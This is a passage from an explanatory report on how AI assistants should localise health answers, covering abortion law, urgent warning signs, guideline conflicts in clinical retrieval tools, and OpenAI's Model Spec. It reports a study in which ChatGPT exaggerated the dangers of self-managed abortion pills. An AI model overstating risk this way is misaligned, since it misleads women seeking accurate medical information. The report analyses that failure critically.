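> Polish law allows abortion only if the pregnancy threatens your life or health or resulted from a crime such as rape. If either might apply, it's best to ask a hospital or a lawyer now, because abortion after a crime has a 12-week limit. The law doesn't punish you for ending your own pregnancy, but someone who helps you or persuades you to do it could go to prison. Some other countries, such as the Netherlands, allow abortion at eight weeks and treat visitors.

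A woman in Texas also needs to know about telehealth:

> Abortion is illegal in Texas except in a medical emergency. The ban doesn't punish you, but people who provide pills or help you could be prosecuted or sued. You can have a legal abortion in another state, such as New Mexico. Some doctors in other states prescribe pills to women in Texas by telehealth. Their own states protect them, but Texas considers this illegal.

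The last three sentences of the Texas reply are the most disputed. People who read compliance strictly would leave them out, while supporters of full information might add the names of services. Telling the woman that telehealth exists, and that Texas considers it illegal, informs her accurately without ordering the pills for her. She should also know the difference between a telehealth prescription and a website that sells pills with no prescriber. The FDA advises against buying mifepristone online outside its programme.

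The answer for Louisiana is similar, but the risk to other people is greater:

> Abortion is illegal in Louisiana except in narrow circumstances, and both abortion pills are controlled drugs there. The law exempts you if you're pregnant and have them for your own use, but a friend who keeps them for you could go to prison. You can have a legal abortion in another state, such as Illinois. Doctors elsewhere prescribe pills to women in Louisiana, but the state treats that as a crime.

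Each of the four women may still be undecided. The assistant can offer to explain the other options in a sentence, but it shouldn't make her listen to arguments for or against abortion before it answers her question.

### When to get urgent care

The warning signs are the same in every country. Bleeding is expected, usually heavier than a period, and lasts 9 to 16 days on average. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* gives precise signs of trouble, which an assistant should use instead of "heavy bleeding". A woman needs urgent care if she has:

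- bleeding that soaks two thick full-size pads an hour for two hours in a row;
- a fever of 38°C (100.4°F) or higher for more than four hours;
- severe abdominal pain, or fainting;
- abdominal pain, weakness, nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea more than 24 hours after taking misoprostol.

The 24-hour limit matters because nausea and chills are common soon after the second drug. The assistant also shouldn't reassure her just because she has no fever, since serious infections can occur without one. Such infections are very rare. About 1 per cent of patients bleed heavily enough to need surgery to empty the womb.

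An ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, is harder to recognise. The FDA estimates that about 2 per cent of pregnancies are ectopic, and that almost 40 per cent of those rupture suddenly unless doctors find and treat them early. The pills do not end an ectopic pregnancy, and the pain and bleeding of a rupture can look like the pills' normal effects. An earlier ultrasound may also have missed the ectopic pregnancy. Pain on one side, pain at the tip of the shoulder or faintness therefore needs emergency care, whether or not the woman has taken any pills. Little or no bleeding after misoprostol is also a reason to contact a clinician, because the treatment has probably failed.

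A woman who fears the police may stay at home instead of going to hospital, so accurate information about the law can protect her health. Texas and Louisiana both exclude treatment for an ectopic pregnancy from their definitions of abortion, and their bans do not penalize the woman herself. The assistant should first tell her to go to hospital, and give the legal details only if she is worried about the law.

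### A test of ChatGPT on self-managed abortion

In *Automating untruths*, McMahon and McMahon (2024) asked ChatGPT 65 questions about self-managed abortion pills and coded the answers, about 11,000 words in total, by theme. ChatGPT described the pills as safe and effective when a clinician managed the process but dangerous when the woman managed it herself. The researchers judged the second claim inaccurate and concluded that ChatGPT repeatedly exaggerated the risk.

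The WHO's evidence supports the paper's main point, because it doesn't show that complications are more common when people take the pills without direct supervision. But the WHO rates its evidence on the safety of doing this as low-certainty, so a better answer would express some uncertainty. The paper also tested only one chatbot, from the first years of ChatGPT, so its results can't show how current assistants behave.

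It also did not test whether the chatbot could adapt to the law in a particular place. The researchers could have asked the eight-week question from Leeds, Warsaw, Houston and Baton Rouge, and had doctors grade the medical content of the answers and local lawyers grade the legal content. A separate grade for each of the four acts would show whether the chatbot, when it refused, had withheld a warning sign or only declined to place an order.

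### Conversations as evidence

A user who tells the assistant where she lives gets a more accurate answer, but she also creates a record that police might want. In 2022 police in Nebraska used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a teenager and her mother discussed abortion pills. The pregnancy was well past Nebraska's then 20-week limit, and in 2023 a judge sentenced the mother to two years in prison. Conversations with an assistant could be even more revealing, because users may describe dates, symptoms, money and the people helping them.

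In Texas and Louisiana, the record of a woman's conversation with an assistant may be more dangerous for other people than for her. The abortion bans exempt her from penalties, but her messages could identify the friend who collected the pills or the doctor who prescribed them. An assistant should therefore not ask for names when it needs only the state and how far along she is.

Location data adds to the risk. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched a network of more than 83,000 licence-plate cameras for a woman after she had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation. A stored network address or travel search could also help the police show where someone went.

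Developers can reduce the danger by using a woman's state for one answer without saving it, keeping these conversations out of advertising and long-term memory, and deleting them quickly. A woman who doesn't want to reveal her state could ask the assistant to compare several. But developers cannot promise complete secrecy. In 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted several months.

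The assistant should never imply that a conversation with it has the same legal protection as one with a doctor or lawyer. If she mentions an investigation, it should suggest that she speak to a lawyer and should not advise her to delete messages, because destroying evidence can itself be a crime.

### Egg donation in Germany and Spain

Fertility care raises some of the same legal questions but is less urgent. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, bans doctors from transferring another woman's egg to a patient. Doctors who do so face up to three years in prison, but the patient and the donor are exempt from punishment. Spain permits egg donation under a 2006 law, and its clinics treat many foreign patients. A woman from Cologne can therefore travel to Valencia, have the treatment legally and return home pregnant.

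An assistant that reported only German law would tell her that egg donation is illegal. She might wrongly conclude that going to Spain would be a crime. A better answer would give both countries' rules and state that the German penalties do not apply to her.

The assistant should answer her German doctor differently, because German criminal law can apply to someone who assists from Germany even when the main act is lawful abroad. A doctor who arranges the treatment or prepares her for it may therefore risk prosecution. The assistant can explain Spanish law to the doctor, but it should recommend getting legal advice before referring her to a particular clinic or prescribing drugs for the transfer.

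She also needs to know that Spanish donors are generally anonymous, so her child may never learn who the donor was, whereas Germany gives children conceived with donor sperm a right to that information. Pregnancies from donated eggs carry a higher risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so she should tell her German obstetrician how she conceived. The assistant can reassure her that she committed no offence by having the treatment in Spain.

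## Midwifery in Zanzibar and chronic fatigue syndrome: tools whose own sources disagree

Even when an assistant retrieves guidelines, the documents in its collection may contradict each other. Two research tools from 2026 had this problem, one for midwives in Zanzibar and one for people with chronic fatigue syndrome and their doctors.

### A phone with 87 documents

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania. It runs on an Android device without an internet connection, because connections there are unreliable. Many of the nurses who deliver babies in Zanzibar lack midwifery training to international standards. When a nurse types a question, the app searches 63,650 passages, gives the three best matches to a small language model and shows an answer with citations.

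The passages come from 87 documents, including guidelines from the WHO, NICE, and British and American professional colleges, field manuals from Hesperian and Médecins Sans Frontières, and publications from Tanzania and Zanzibar. The local documents mainly cover training, service standards and what midwives may do, so for many treatment questions the app has only foreign or international guidance, even though its users' location is known.

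MAM-AI is a prototype that nobody has tested in clinical use. A funding delay stopped a planned study with nurses, so the evidence comes from benchmarks marked by language models. The app works only in English, while the setting is Swahili-speaking. On 312 Kenyan cases, its model's answers included 33 per cent of the key facts without retrieved passages and 28 per cent with them. Ren keeps retrieval anyway, because nurses can check a cited page and a passage may contain a local dose or protocol that the model can't supply on its own.

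### Sixteen contradictions

Ren found the conflicts while testing whether models stay within their sources. Ren gave the models suitable passages for 2,989 questions and used two other models to find answers that contradicted or went beyond the text. In 16 cases, two passages gave conflicting advice, so an answer that followed one contradicted the other. Ren checked all 16 against the original documents. The collection probably contains more conflicts, since nobody has compared the documents systematically.

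The sources disagree on when a woman who vomits after taking emergency contraceptive pills should repeat the dose. Hesperian's *A Book for Midwives* advises repeating it if she vomits within three hours. The WHO's limit is two hours for the same kind of pill and three hours for a different drug, ulipristal. If she vomits after two and a half hours, the nurse needs to know which pill she took, and may still find that the sources disagree. The American CDC also uses three hours, so Hesperian's limit has more support than the collection suggests.

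Two WHO documents also disagree about when the active phase of labour begins. The WHO's midwifery education modules start it when the cervix has opened to 4 cm, and its Labour Care Guide starts it at 5 cm. Midwives begin charting progress in the active phase, and the modules expect the cervix to open about 1 cm an hour from then on. A woman who stays at 4 cm for several hours would not yet be in active labour under the Labour Care Guide. A midwife following the modules would find her progress worryingly slow, and she might be given drugs to speed up labour or be sent to hospital.

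These two conflicts need different solutions. The 5 cm threshold that the WHO adopted in 2018 replaced the one in the older modules, so telling a nurse that "WHO documents disagree" would be accurate but unhelpful. Whoever maintains the collection should mark the old passage as superseded. The assistant would then need to mention 4 cm only if the nurse's clinic still uses a chart that starts there. The contraception conflict is a current disagreement, so deleting a document would only hide it.

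The app instructs the model to use and cite the retrieved passages but gives it no rule for passages that conflict. Ren lists several possible rules: prefer the local or most recent protocol, show both positions with their sources, or flag the conflict to the clinician. Ren leaves the choice open because clinicians need to help make it.

Each of these rules works only if the model receives both passages. The app retrieves three passages at a time, so it may find the two-hour rule and miss the three-hour one. The nurse would then see a confident answer with a genuine citation and no sign that the sources disagree.

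### A Kenyan clinic network that chose one standard

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, avoided much of this problem by deciding in advance which guidance to use. Its assistant, AI Consult, reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The developers adapted its instructions to Kenyan guidelines, common local diseases and Penda's own protocols.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness, Adan and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. No clinicians in the study used an unadapted version of the tool, so it can't show how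 much of the improvement came from the Kenyan guidance.

A clinic network can choose one standard because it employs the clinicians and writes the protocols, but a general assistant has no employer to make that choice. For some illnesses, the authorities also still disagree with each other.

### The dispute over exercise for ME/CFS

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), causes severe exhaustion, pain, and problems with sleep and concentration. Its core symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms that typically starts 12 to 48 hours after even slight effort and can last for weeks. No laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis.

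Graded exercise therapy starts from what a patient can manage and increases activity in fixed steps. NICE explains that the therapy assumes inactivity and loss of fitness keep chronic fatigue syndrome going. Its 2007 guideline recommended the therapy, but its 2021 guideline, NG206, tells clinicians not to offer it. The 2021 text, reproduced by the GP magazine Pulse, also rules out exercise as a cure, but it allows specialist teams to run activity programmes without fixed increases.

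Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) reviewed the same question for the health ministry. For its final report, *Myalgische Enzephalomyelitis / Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)* (N21-01, 2023), IQWiG started with 85 randomised trials and excluded 77 that neither required participants to have post-exertional malaise nor reported how many did. Two of the remaining eight, PACE and GETSET, compared graded exercise with standard medical care. The table shows the share of patients who said their general health was much or very much better.

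| Trial and follow-up | Graded exercise | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, 12 weeks | 25% | 5% |
| PACE, 52 weeks | 41% | 25% |
| PACE, about 31 months | 48% | 42% |
| GETSET, 12 weeks | 18% | 5% |
| GETSET, about 15 months | 29% | 24% |

The early differences were large, but the final difference in each trial was not statistically significant. Patients also knew which treatment they were getting, which can affect how they rate their own health. In a six-minute walking test, many patients covered only a few metres more.

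The two institutes disagree partly about whether the PACE participants had the illness as doctors now define it. PACE did not require participants to have post-exertional malaise, and NICE's evidence review marked the trial down for this, in a passage quoted in the patient forum thread *Germany*. IQWiG also accepted trials in which enough participants had the symptom, with a threshold of 80 per cent according to the European ME Coalition's *The IQWiG report on ME/CFS in Germany*.

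IQWiG and NICE also handle uncertainty about harm differently. Many patients report that exercise programmes made them worse. IQWiG could not tell whether those programmes had followed the method used in the trials, and the trial data were too weak to rule out serious side effects. Its draft report, *ME/CFS* (2022), found a "hint" of benefit. The final report withdrew that conclusion, as IQWiG's *ME/CFS* (2023) explains, and left the decision to informed patients and their doctors. NICE decided that clinicians should not offer the treatment at all.

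IQWiG and NICE therefore disagree less about graded exercise than they first appear to, because neither recommends it. They differ more clearly on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment. IQWiG still sees a hint (its weakest positive rating) of short- and medium-term benefit in mild to moderate illness. NICE supports CBT only for managing symptoms and reducing distress. Some researchers think NICE got both treatments wrong. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* criticises NICE's methods and calls the change from 2007 a "U-turn".

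### A register of known disagreements

In *ARCagent*, Chen (2026) built a tool to show these conflicts to patients and clinicians. It contains 1,706 passages from ten sources, including NICE, IQWiG and the American CDC. It also has a conflict registry, a text file that records each source's position on four disputes: graded exercise, CBT, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. The tool answers a question in four steps.

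1. It compares the question with lists of phrases for each dispute. The lists include everyday wording, so "can I exercise with ME/CFS" triggers the exercise dispute.
2. It ranks the passages by how well they match the question's words, topic and clinical purpose. Passages marked as conflicting gain points if the question triggered a dispute and lose points if it didn't. The tool keeps at most six passages, with no more than two from any source.
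3. It looks up the position of each source it has retrieved. If the positions differ, it adds an instruction to report the conflict and name both sources. If they agree, it adds a note of consensus.
4. A general model, Grok-4.20, writes the answer with citations, in plain language for patients or clinical language for doctors.

With the registry, the language model doesn't have to detect the conflict itself, which earlier models did badly. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, tested three models from 2025 on pairs of recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines about one class of diabetes drugs. The models detected 8 to 18 per cent of the conflicts. A system that translated the recommendations into formal logic did much better, although the researchers had built the test from that system's own output, which probably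 helped it. Current models may do better too, but a registry would still let clinicians check the list of conflicts before anyone asks a question.

A register can also repeat a mistake in every answer. ARCagent's sample answer on graded exercise gives the doctor IQWiG's finding of a low-certainty, short-term benefit but omits its final conclusion that it could not reliably weigh benefit against harm. In another example, the tool treats cognitive impairment as compulsory under the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 criteria, which also accept orthostatic intolerance (symptoms that get worse on standing) in its place. Both errors make the sources seem to disagree in ways that they don't.

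Step 2 carries a different risk. If a patient's wording doesn't match any of the phrases, the tool ranks the conflicting passages lower. This keeps unnecessary disputes out of ordinary answers, but it could also hide an important one.

### Did the register improve the answers?

Chen tested the tool on 1,200 questions. A small language model checked how many of the expected points each answer contained, and three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 question-and-answer pairs.

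| | All questions | Questions about conflicts | Student ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCagent | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
| Grok-4.20 without retrieval | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| ARCagent, retrieval-first version | 89.3 | 86.2 | 89.5 |

ARCagent scored highest on the automated test, but the students rated plain Grok half a point higher. That gap is too small to show that Grok was better, but it means only the automated marking supports ARCagent's claimed advantage. Chen also drew some test questions from guidelines in ARCagent's own collection, which favours ARCagent.

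The retrieval-first version, which lacks the adaptive ranking, did worse than Grok with no documents. Retrieval did not help MAM-AI's small model either, so adding documents does not reliably improve an assistant's answers. When Chen removed the IQWiG passages, the score on conflict questions fell only from 92.5 to 90.7. Either the model could already give the German position without those passages, or reporting that position adds little to the test score.

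In Chen's main example, a clinician asks whether graded exercise is still recommended. The paper's discussion describes plain Grok as treating the therapy as established, but in the answer printed in the paper, Grok advised against it, cited NICE and the CDC, and recommended pacing (staying within one's energy limits). It left out only the German review. ARCagent's answer was more complete, but a doctor who followed either answer would do much the same thing.

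### What conflicting advice does to people

Telling people about a disagreement can itself have drawbacks. Nagler, Yzer and Rothman (2019), in *Effects of Media Exposure to Conflicting Information About Mammography*, randomly assigned about 1,500 American women aged 35 to 55 to read news stories with different amounts of conflict over breast screening. Stories with more conflict left readers more confused and more negative about health advice.

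The effect can spread to other subjects. In a later experiment, *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses to Subsequent Unrelated Health Messages* (2022), Nagler and colleagues showed people conflicting news on several health topics, and those people were then less receptive to messages about unrelated behaviours on which experts agree. An assistant that mentions every minor difference between guidelines could therefore weaken trust in undisputed advice.

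But users can still encounter disagreement that an assistant doesn't mention. When Nagler and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American adults in April 2020, about three-quarters had recently heard conflicting information about COVID-19 from health experts or politicians. People who discover a dispute after an assistant has given them a single confident answer may trust the assistant less next time.

The experiments also tested news stories, which usually leave the reader to decide what to do. An assistant can explain why the sources differ and suggest a next step. This might reduce the confusion, but developers should test it by comparing an answer that gives only the local advice, one that adds the disagreement, and one that also adds a recommendation.

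### Which source goes first

An assistant should normally start with the authority that governs the user's care. For a nurse in Zanzibar, this means the local protocol if there is one, then current WHO guidance, then a field manual. For a patient in Leeds, NICE guidance comes first. The order of sources should not depend on which passage the search program ranked highest.

Each source needs a date and a short description, such as "England's 2021 guideline" or "a 2023 German evidence review", so that readers can tell instructions for clinicians from an assessment of research. A recent manual may repeat an old threshold, so whoever maintains the collection should also record when each body last reviewed the recommendation. Where the official decision is itself contested, as with the American vaccine schedule, the assistant also has to consider how the authority reached it.

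An experiment supports the earlier warning about giving both sides equal space. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts took each side of an issue. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people became worse at telling issues on which experts largely agreed from issues that divided them. Presenting two equally long arguments and adding that most experts reject one of them may therefore not be enough to convey the consensus.

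ARCagent's method is vulnerable to this because it reduces each source's position to a broad direction, then requires the model to name both sides whenever the directions differ. A conclusion of "we can't tell whether it helps" can then appear as support for the treatment. A better register would include "no conclusion" as a position and record the strength of the evidence behind each position. The assistant could then leave out a weakly supported minority view unless the user asks about it or their own health authority holds it. If the assistant mentions the view, one sentence on the view and its evidence is usually enough.

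### When to give a recommendation too

Sometimes the sources disagree but the next step is the same. Ren's collection contains different time limits for deciding that a placenta is retained after birth, but whichever limit is used, the nurse must act immediately if the mother is bleeding heavily. The assistant should give that instruction first and mention the time limits later, if at all.

Where the next steps differ, developers and clinicians can compare the harm from each possible mistake. An unnecessary second dose of emergency contraception may cause more nausea and use up pills, while a missed dose could lead to an unwanted pregnancy. If clinicians in Zanzibar agreed that this favours repeating the dose, the assistant could tell the nurse:

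> For combined or progestin-only pills, WHO says to repeat the dose if she vomits within two hours, while *A Book for Midwives* says three. I'd follow your clinic's protocol if it gives a limit. If it doesn't, it's reasonable to offer another dose, because she vomited after two and a half hours and a missed dose could lead to pregnancy.

A patient in Berlin who asks whether graded exercise could help her ME/CFS needs more caution, because both the benefit and the harm are uncertain:

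> A 2023 German review found that exercise programmes with fixed increases had small benefits for some people with mild or moderate ME/CFS, but it couldn't rule out serious harm and reached no overall verdict. England's guideline advises against these programmes. It's best not to start one on your own. You could ask your doctor about pacing, which means planning your activity to stay within your energy limits. If you're already on a programme and feel worse in the days after a session, it's worth telling your doctor before the next increase.

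The reply puts the German review first because she lives in Germany, but it doesn't present the review as support for exercise. It also doesn't oversell pacing. IQWiG found a striking lack of good studies on pacing, so if she asks how well it works, the assistant should tell her that.

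## OpenAI's rules on localisation: writing the behaviour down

Putting the German review first settles the answer for one patient in Berlin, but a company whose assistant serves hundreds of millions of people needs a rule that covers such cases in advance. Its engineers must be able to train a model on the rule, and outsiders must be able to tell when the model breaks it.

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a behaviour specification that publicly describes how its models should act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes it mainly for people, not for the model. A user who gets a strange answer can check whether it is a fault or what OpenAI intended. The company says it usually writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. It also admits that training lags behind revisions, cannot cover every situation and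 sometimes teaches the wrong lesson.

The newest edition of the Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the update because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company still concedes its models do not fully follow the Spec.

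### Who can overrule whom

A model receives instructions from OpenAI, which writes the Spec and can add its own messages to a conversation. It also receives them from the business that builds a product on the model, such as a hospital, and from the user who types a question. OpenAI calls the business the "developer", but "operator" is clearer here because the company that trains the model is a developer too. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

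OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, has five levels.

| Level | Who can override it | A rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation | Try to prevent imminent harm |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable law |
| Developer | The operator | Give medical information without definitive advice |
| User | The operator or user, explicitly | Be objective and don't lie |
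| Guideline | The operator or user, even by implication | Don't avoid a topic because it is controversial |

A hospital in Lille could therefore tell the assistant to give its doctors firm advice, but could not tell it to ignore French law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 edition with the previous one and found that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged and that the "red lines", OpenAI's most basic commitments, had not changed. The stated purpose of the root level now puts more weight on preventing violations of applicable law. Later revisions may have reworded individual rules in the 2025 edition.

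According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition of the Model Spec adds an explanation of how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This matters for location, though a remembered home address could mislead the model about someone who is planning care abroad.

### Two promises about localisation

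Governments have asked OpenAI for versions of its assistant adapted to their countries. The first example OpenAI has published is a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI made two promises about such versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a statement dated 6 February 2026.

Under OpenAI's rules, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires the assistant to leave something out, it must state in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything it adds.

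Suppose a country banned information on where to get abortion pills. An assistant that kept the second promise would answer the medical part of a question and then add:

> I've left out where to get these pills because the law in your country doesn't allow me to tell you.

The woman would know that the answer was incomplete and that she could look elsewhere. The notice has to appear every time because she may read only one answer, perhaps in a screenshot from a friend.

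The promise to identify additions could matter as much. Several American states have passed laws requiring doctors to tell abortion patients that the pills' effects may be reversible, a claim that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists considers unproven. If a similar law covered AI assistants, OpenAI's rule would require the model to mark the statement as a legal addition, so that users did not mistake it for medical advice.

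But a government could ban the notice as well as the information. OpenAI's published rules don't cover that case. The company would have to withdraw from the country, defy the law or break its promise.

OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Under the 2025 rule on local law, its models will still provide such information where OpenAI's basic principles require it. Neither text defines "safety-critical". The signs of dangerous bleeding after an abortion surely qualify, and a supplier's address probably doesn't. The latest week of pregnancy for taking abortion pills at home is harder to classify, and a government that opposes abortion might classify it differently from a doctor. A developer should list the categories of information it considers safety-critical before a government asks it to remove one.

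The promises are also limited to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require operators and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, so OpenAI's own example of localisation may have weaker protection.

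OpenAI's texts are not entirely consistent about when an assistant must tell users that it has left something out for legal reasons. The 2025 Spec puts this notice in a system-level rule, which operators can't switch off, while the February statement lists it among the commitments for consumer products. The texts don't make clear whether a patient using a hospital's app would see the notice.

### Two correct answers, one set of facts

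The first promise, that localisation cannot change the facts, seems to forbid local medical answers. For the woman whose blood pressure is 134/84, the correct answer is that she has high blood pressure if she is in Chicago but not if she is in Leeds. One of these answers therefore seems to break the promise.

The assistant can avoid most of the conflict by naming the authority behind each recommendation. If it says "134/84 is high blood pressure", it is right under the American guideline and wrong under the English one. It can instead say that American guidelines diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80 and English ones from 140/90, which is true everywhere. The assistant can then give the same facts in every country, including the trial results and what each panel decided, and change only which recommendation it gives first.

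An engineer can check this by asking whether every sentence in the Leeds answer would still be true if the woman in Chicago read it, even though the answer may be useless to her. "In England, this doesn't count as high blood pressure" passes, but "You don't have high blood pressure" fails because it doesn't say which country's definition it uses.

Attributing guidance to its source also fits OpenAI's 2025 rule on medical, legal and financial questions. Under that rule, the model should give the user information, avoid definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional where appropriate. In OpenAI's example, a user feels dizzy on standing up. The model should explain that a sudden drop in blood pressure is a typical cause and mention when to see a doctor, but not simply announce the diagnosis. "NICE doesn't recommend tablets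 at this level" counts as information under this rule, and it still answers the question from the woman in Leeds.

Keeping localised answers balanced is harder than keeping them true. If the assistant names only NICE to the woman in Leeds and only the American panel to the woman in Chicago, both answers are true, but neither woman learns that experts disagree. A strict reading of OpenAI's promise would require both answers to include the same range of positions, which would turn every reply into a survey of guidelines.

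On a looser and more practical reading, the assistant would give the same facts to anyone who asked, and would volunteer a foreign position when leaving it out would mislead. OpenAI's rule on honesty supports this reading, because it says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying. So the assistant would mention foreign guidelines to the woman in Leeds if she had had a heart attack, but not if her risk were low.

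When an authority misdescribes the evidence, as the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism does, an assistant in any country could report and attribute its position accurately and still leave the reader misinformed. Under the 2025 rule on objectivity, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support and give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. The assistant would therefore have to add what the independent studies found.

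An assistant that gave Germans the lowest estimate of metamizole's risk and Swedes the highest would also be changing the balance of facts by country, even if it cited a correct source for each. It should give both the same range of estimates, followed by their own regulator's decision.

An assistant that acts for the user also has to choose which guideline to follow. It can attribute a statement to a particular guideline, but a prescription it prepares must specify either three days of an antibiotic or five. The assistant should usually follow local guidance and show the clinician which guideline it used before they sign.

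Operators can also weaken the promise, because objectivity is a user-level default that they can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A health ministry could similarly tell its app to present only the national position on a vaccine.

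OpenAI partly guards against this by forbidding the model from silently applying an operator's instructions when that would mislead the user, unless the operator has marked them as confidential. In another of the company's examples, an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By analogy, a hospital's assistant that may use only guidance from England should say so when a patient asks what American doctors recommend.

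### What the published rules leave out

OpenAI's rule on local law covers legal obligations, but most clinical guidelines are only advice. The rule would require the assistant to respect Louisiana's law on abortion pills, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should use the English or the American threshold for blood pressure. The value OpenAI calls "care" in the new edition comes closer to covering guidelines, since it includes following relevant social and professional norms. A local guideline is arguably such a norm, though that still leaves open whose norms apply when a German doctor treats a patient in Austria.

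Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has no rule for choosing between national guidelines either. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and plain answers where the evidence is clear. An operator may restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI's promise is stronger on one point, because Claude need not explain why it can't help, so a user might not learn that a law was the reason.

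Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Good judgement may handle a conflict between guidelines that no rule-writer foresaw, but a written rule makes it easier for a patient or regulator to show that an answer was wrong. For medical guidance that varies by country, a written rule is better, because two patients who ask the same question in the same city should get the same advice.

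Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rules in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month that the draft rules rank human control above capability and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Those priorities don't help a model choose between two competent medical panels that disagree.

### Keeping a health product out of some countries

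A company can also avoid the problem by not offering a health product everywhere. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the United States. OpenAI may have expanded the product to more countries since.

Restricting a health product to certain countries makes sense when a company cannot yet meet other countries' rules on medical data or medical devices, or hasn't tested the product's answers against their guidance. But the company still needs a rule for its general assistant, because people in the excluded countries can ask it about their blood pressure, and it may answer with American thresholds. The restriction also usually depends on where the account is registered, so it doesn't cover an American customer who falls ill in Spain.

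### A specimen rule

The following rule covers questions about a person's diagnosis, tests, treatment, drugs or reproductive care. An engineer could put it in a model's instructions and use it to mark answers.

1. **Identify urgency.** If the symptoms could need care today in any country, begin with what to do and how soon. Do not search or ask a question first.
2. **Establish place and role.** Use the place of care that the user gives, then the operator's setting. Treat a home address or the user's language as a clue only. If the place is unknown and would change the next step, ask one question or state an assumption. Assume that the user is a patient unless the user or operator indicates otherwise.
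3. **Find current local guidance.** Check who issued it, when, for which patients, and whether it is still in force. If there is none, or the search fails, tell the user and name any substitute, such as a WHO guideline.
4. **Check whether authorities differ materially.** Compare the local recommendation with the WHO's and that of at least one other major authority. A difference is material if it would change what this user should do next. Also check the developer's published list of official recommendations that independent experts seriously dispute.
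5. **Separate medicine from law.** Work out the medical answer first. Then state what the law allows, whom it can punish and the date of the information. If a law requires an omission, say what kind of information is missing and why. Never omit warning signs.
6. **Answer, attribute and disclose.** Give the local recommendation first and name its source. If step 4 found a material difference, add who differs, what they recommend and, if known, why. Otherwise stop.

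Urgency comes first, as in the headache case. Step 5 comes after the medical comparison so that a restrictive law cannot change what the assistant reports about a drug's safety.

The rule needs some exceptions. A question about how a drug works doesn't depend on the country, so the assistant can skip steps 2 to 4. If a clinician names a guideline, the assistant should provide that guideline and warn them if it is out of date. If a user doesn't want to reveal their location, the assistant can compare guidance from several countries. When asked about abortion, it should distinguish information from practical help. It should never use a foreign guideline to encourage a patient to change a prescribed dose without talking to a doctor or pharmacist.

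A hospital will want to adapt the rule to its own staff and patients.

| | The hospital may | The hospital may not |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Add its own emergency number and protocol | Remove urgent advice |
| Place and role | Set the country and treat logged-in staff as clinicians | Apply its country to care that will take place elsewhere |
| Local guidance | Put its own protocol before the national guideline | Present its protocol as the national guideline |
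| Differences | Move them to a second screen for staff | Have the assistant deny them when someone asks |
| Law | Limit which services the assistant discusses | Hide the fact that something is missing |
| Answer | Ask for short, firm recommendations | Remove the source |

The right-hand column is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which gives operators more freedom over objectivity. For example, a religiously affiliated hospital may decide that its assistant will not discuss abortion. Under the specimen rule, the assistant would have to tell the patient that it cannot discuss abortion, and it would still recognise a possible ectopic pregnancy as an emergency.

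### The rule applied to a glucose test

A woman in Manchester is 27 weeks pregnant and has been tested for gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy and can make the baby grow too large. Her blood glucose was 5.3 millimoles per litre before a sugary drink and 7.1 two hours after it. She feels well and asks the assistant whether the numbers are all right.

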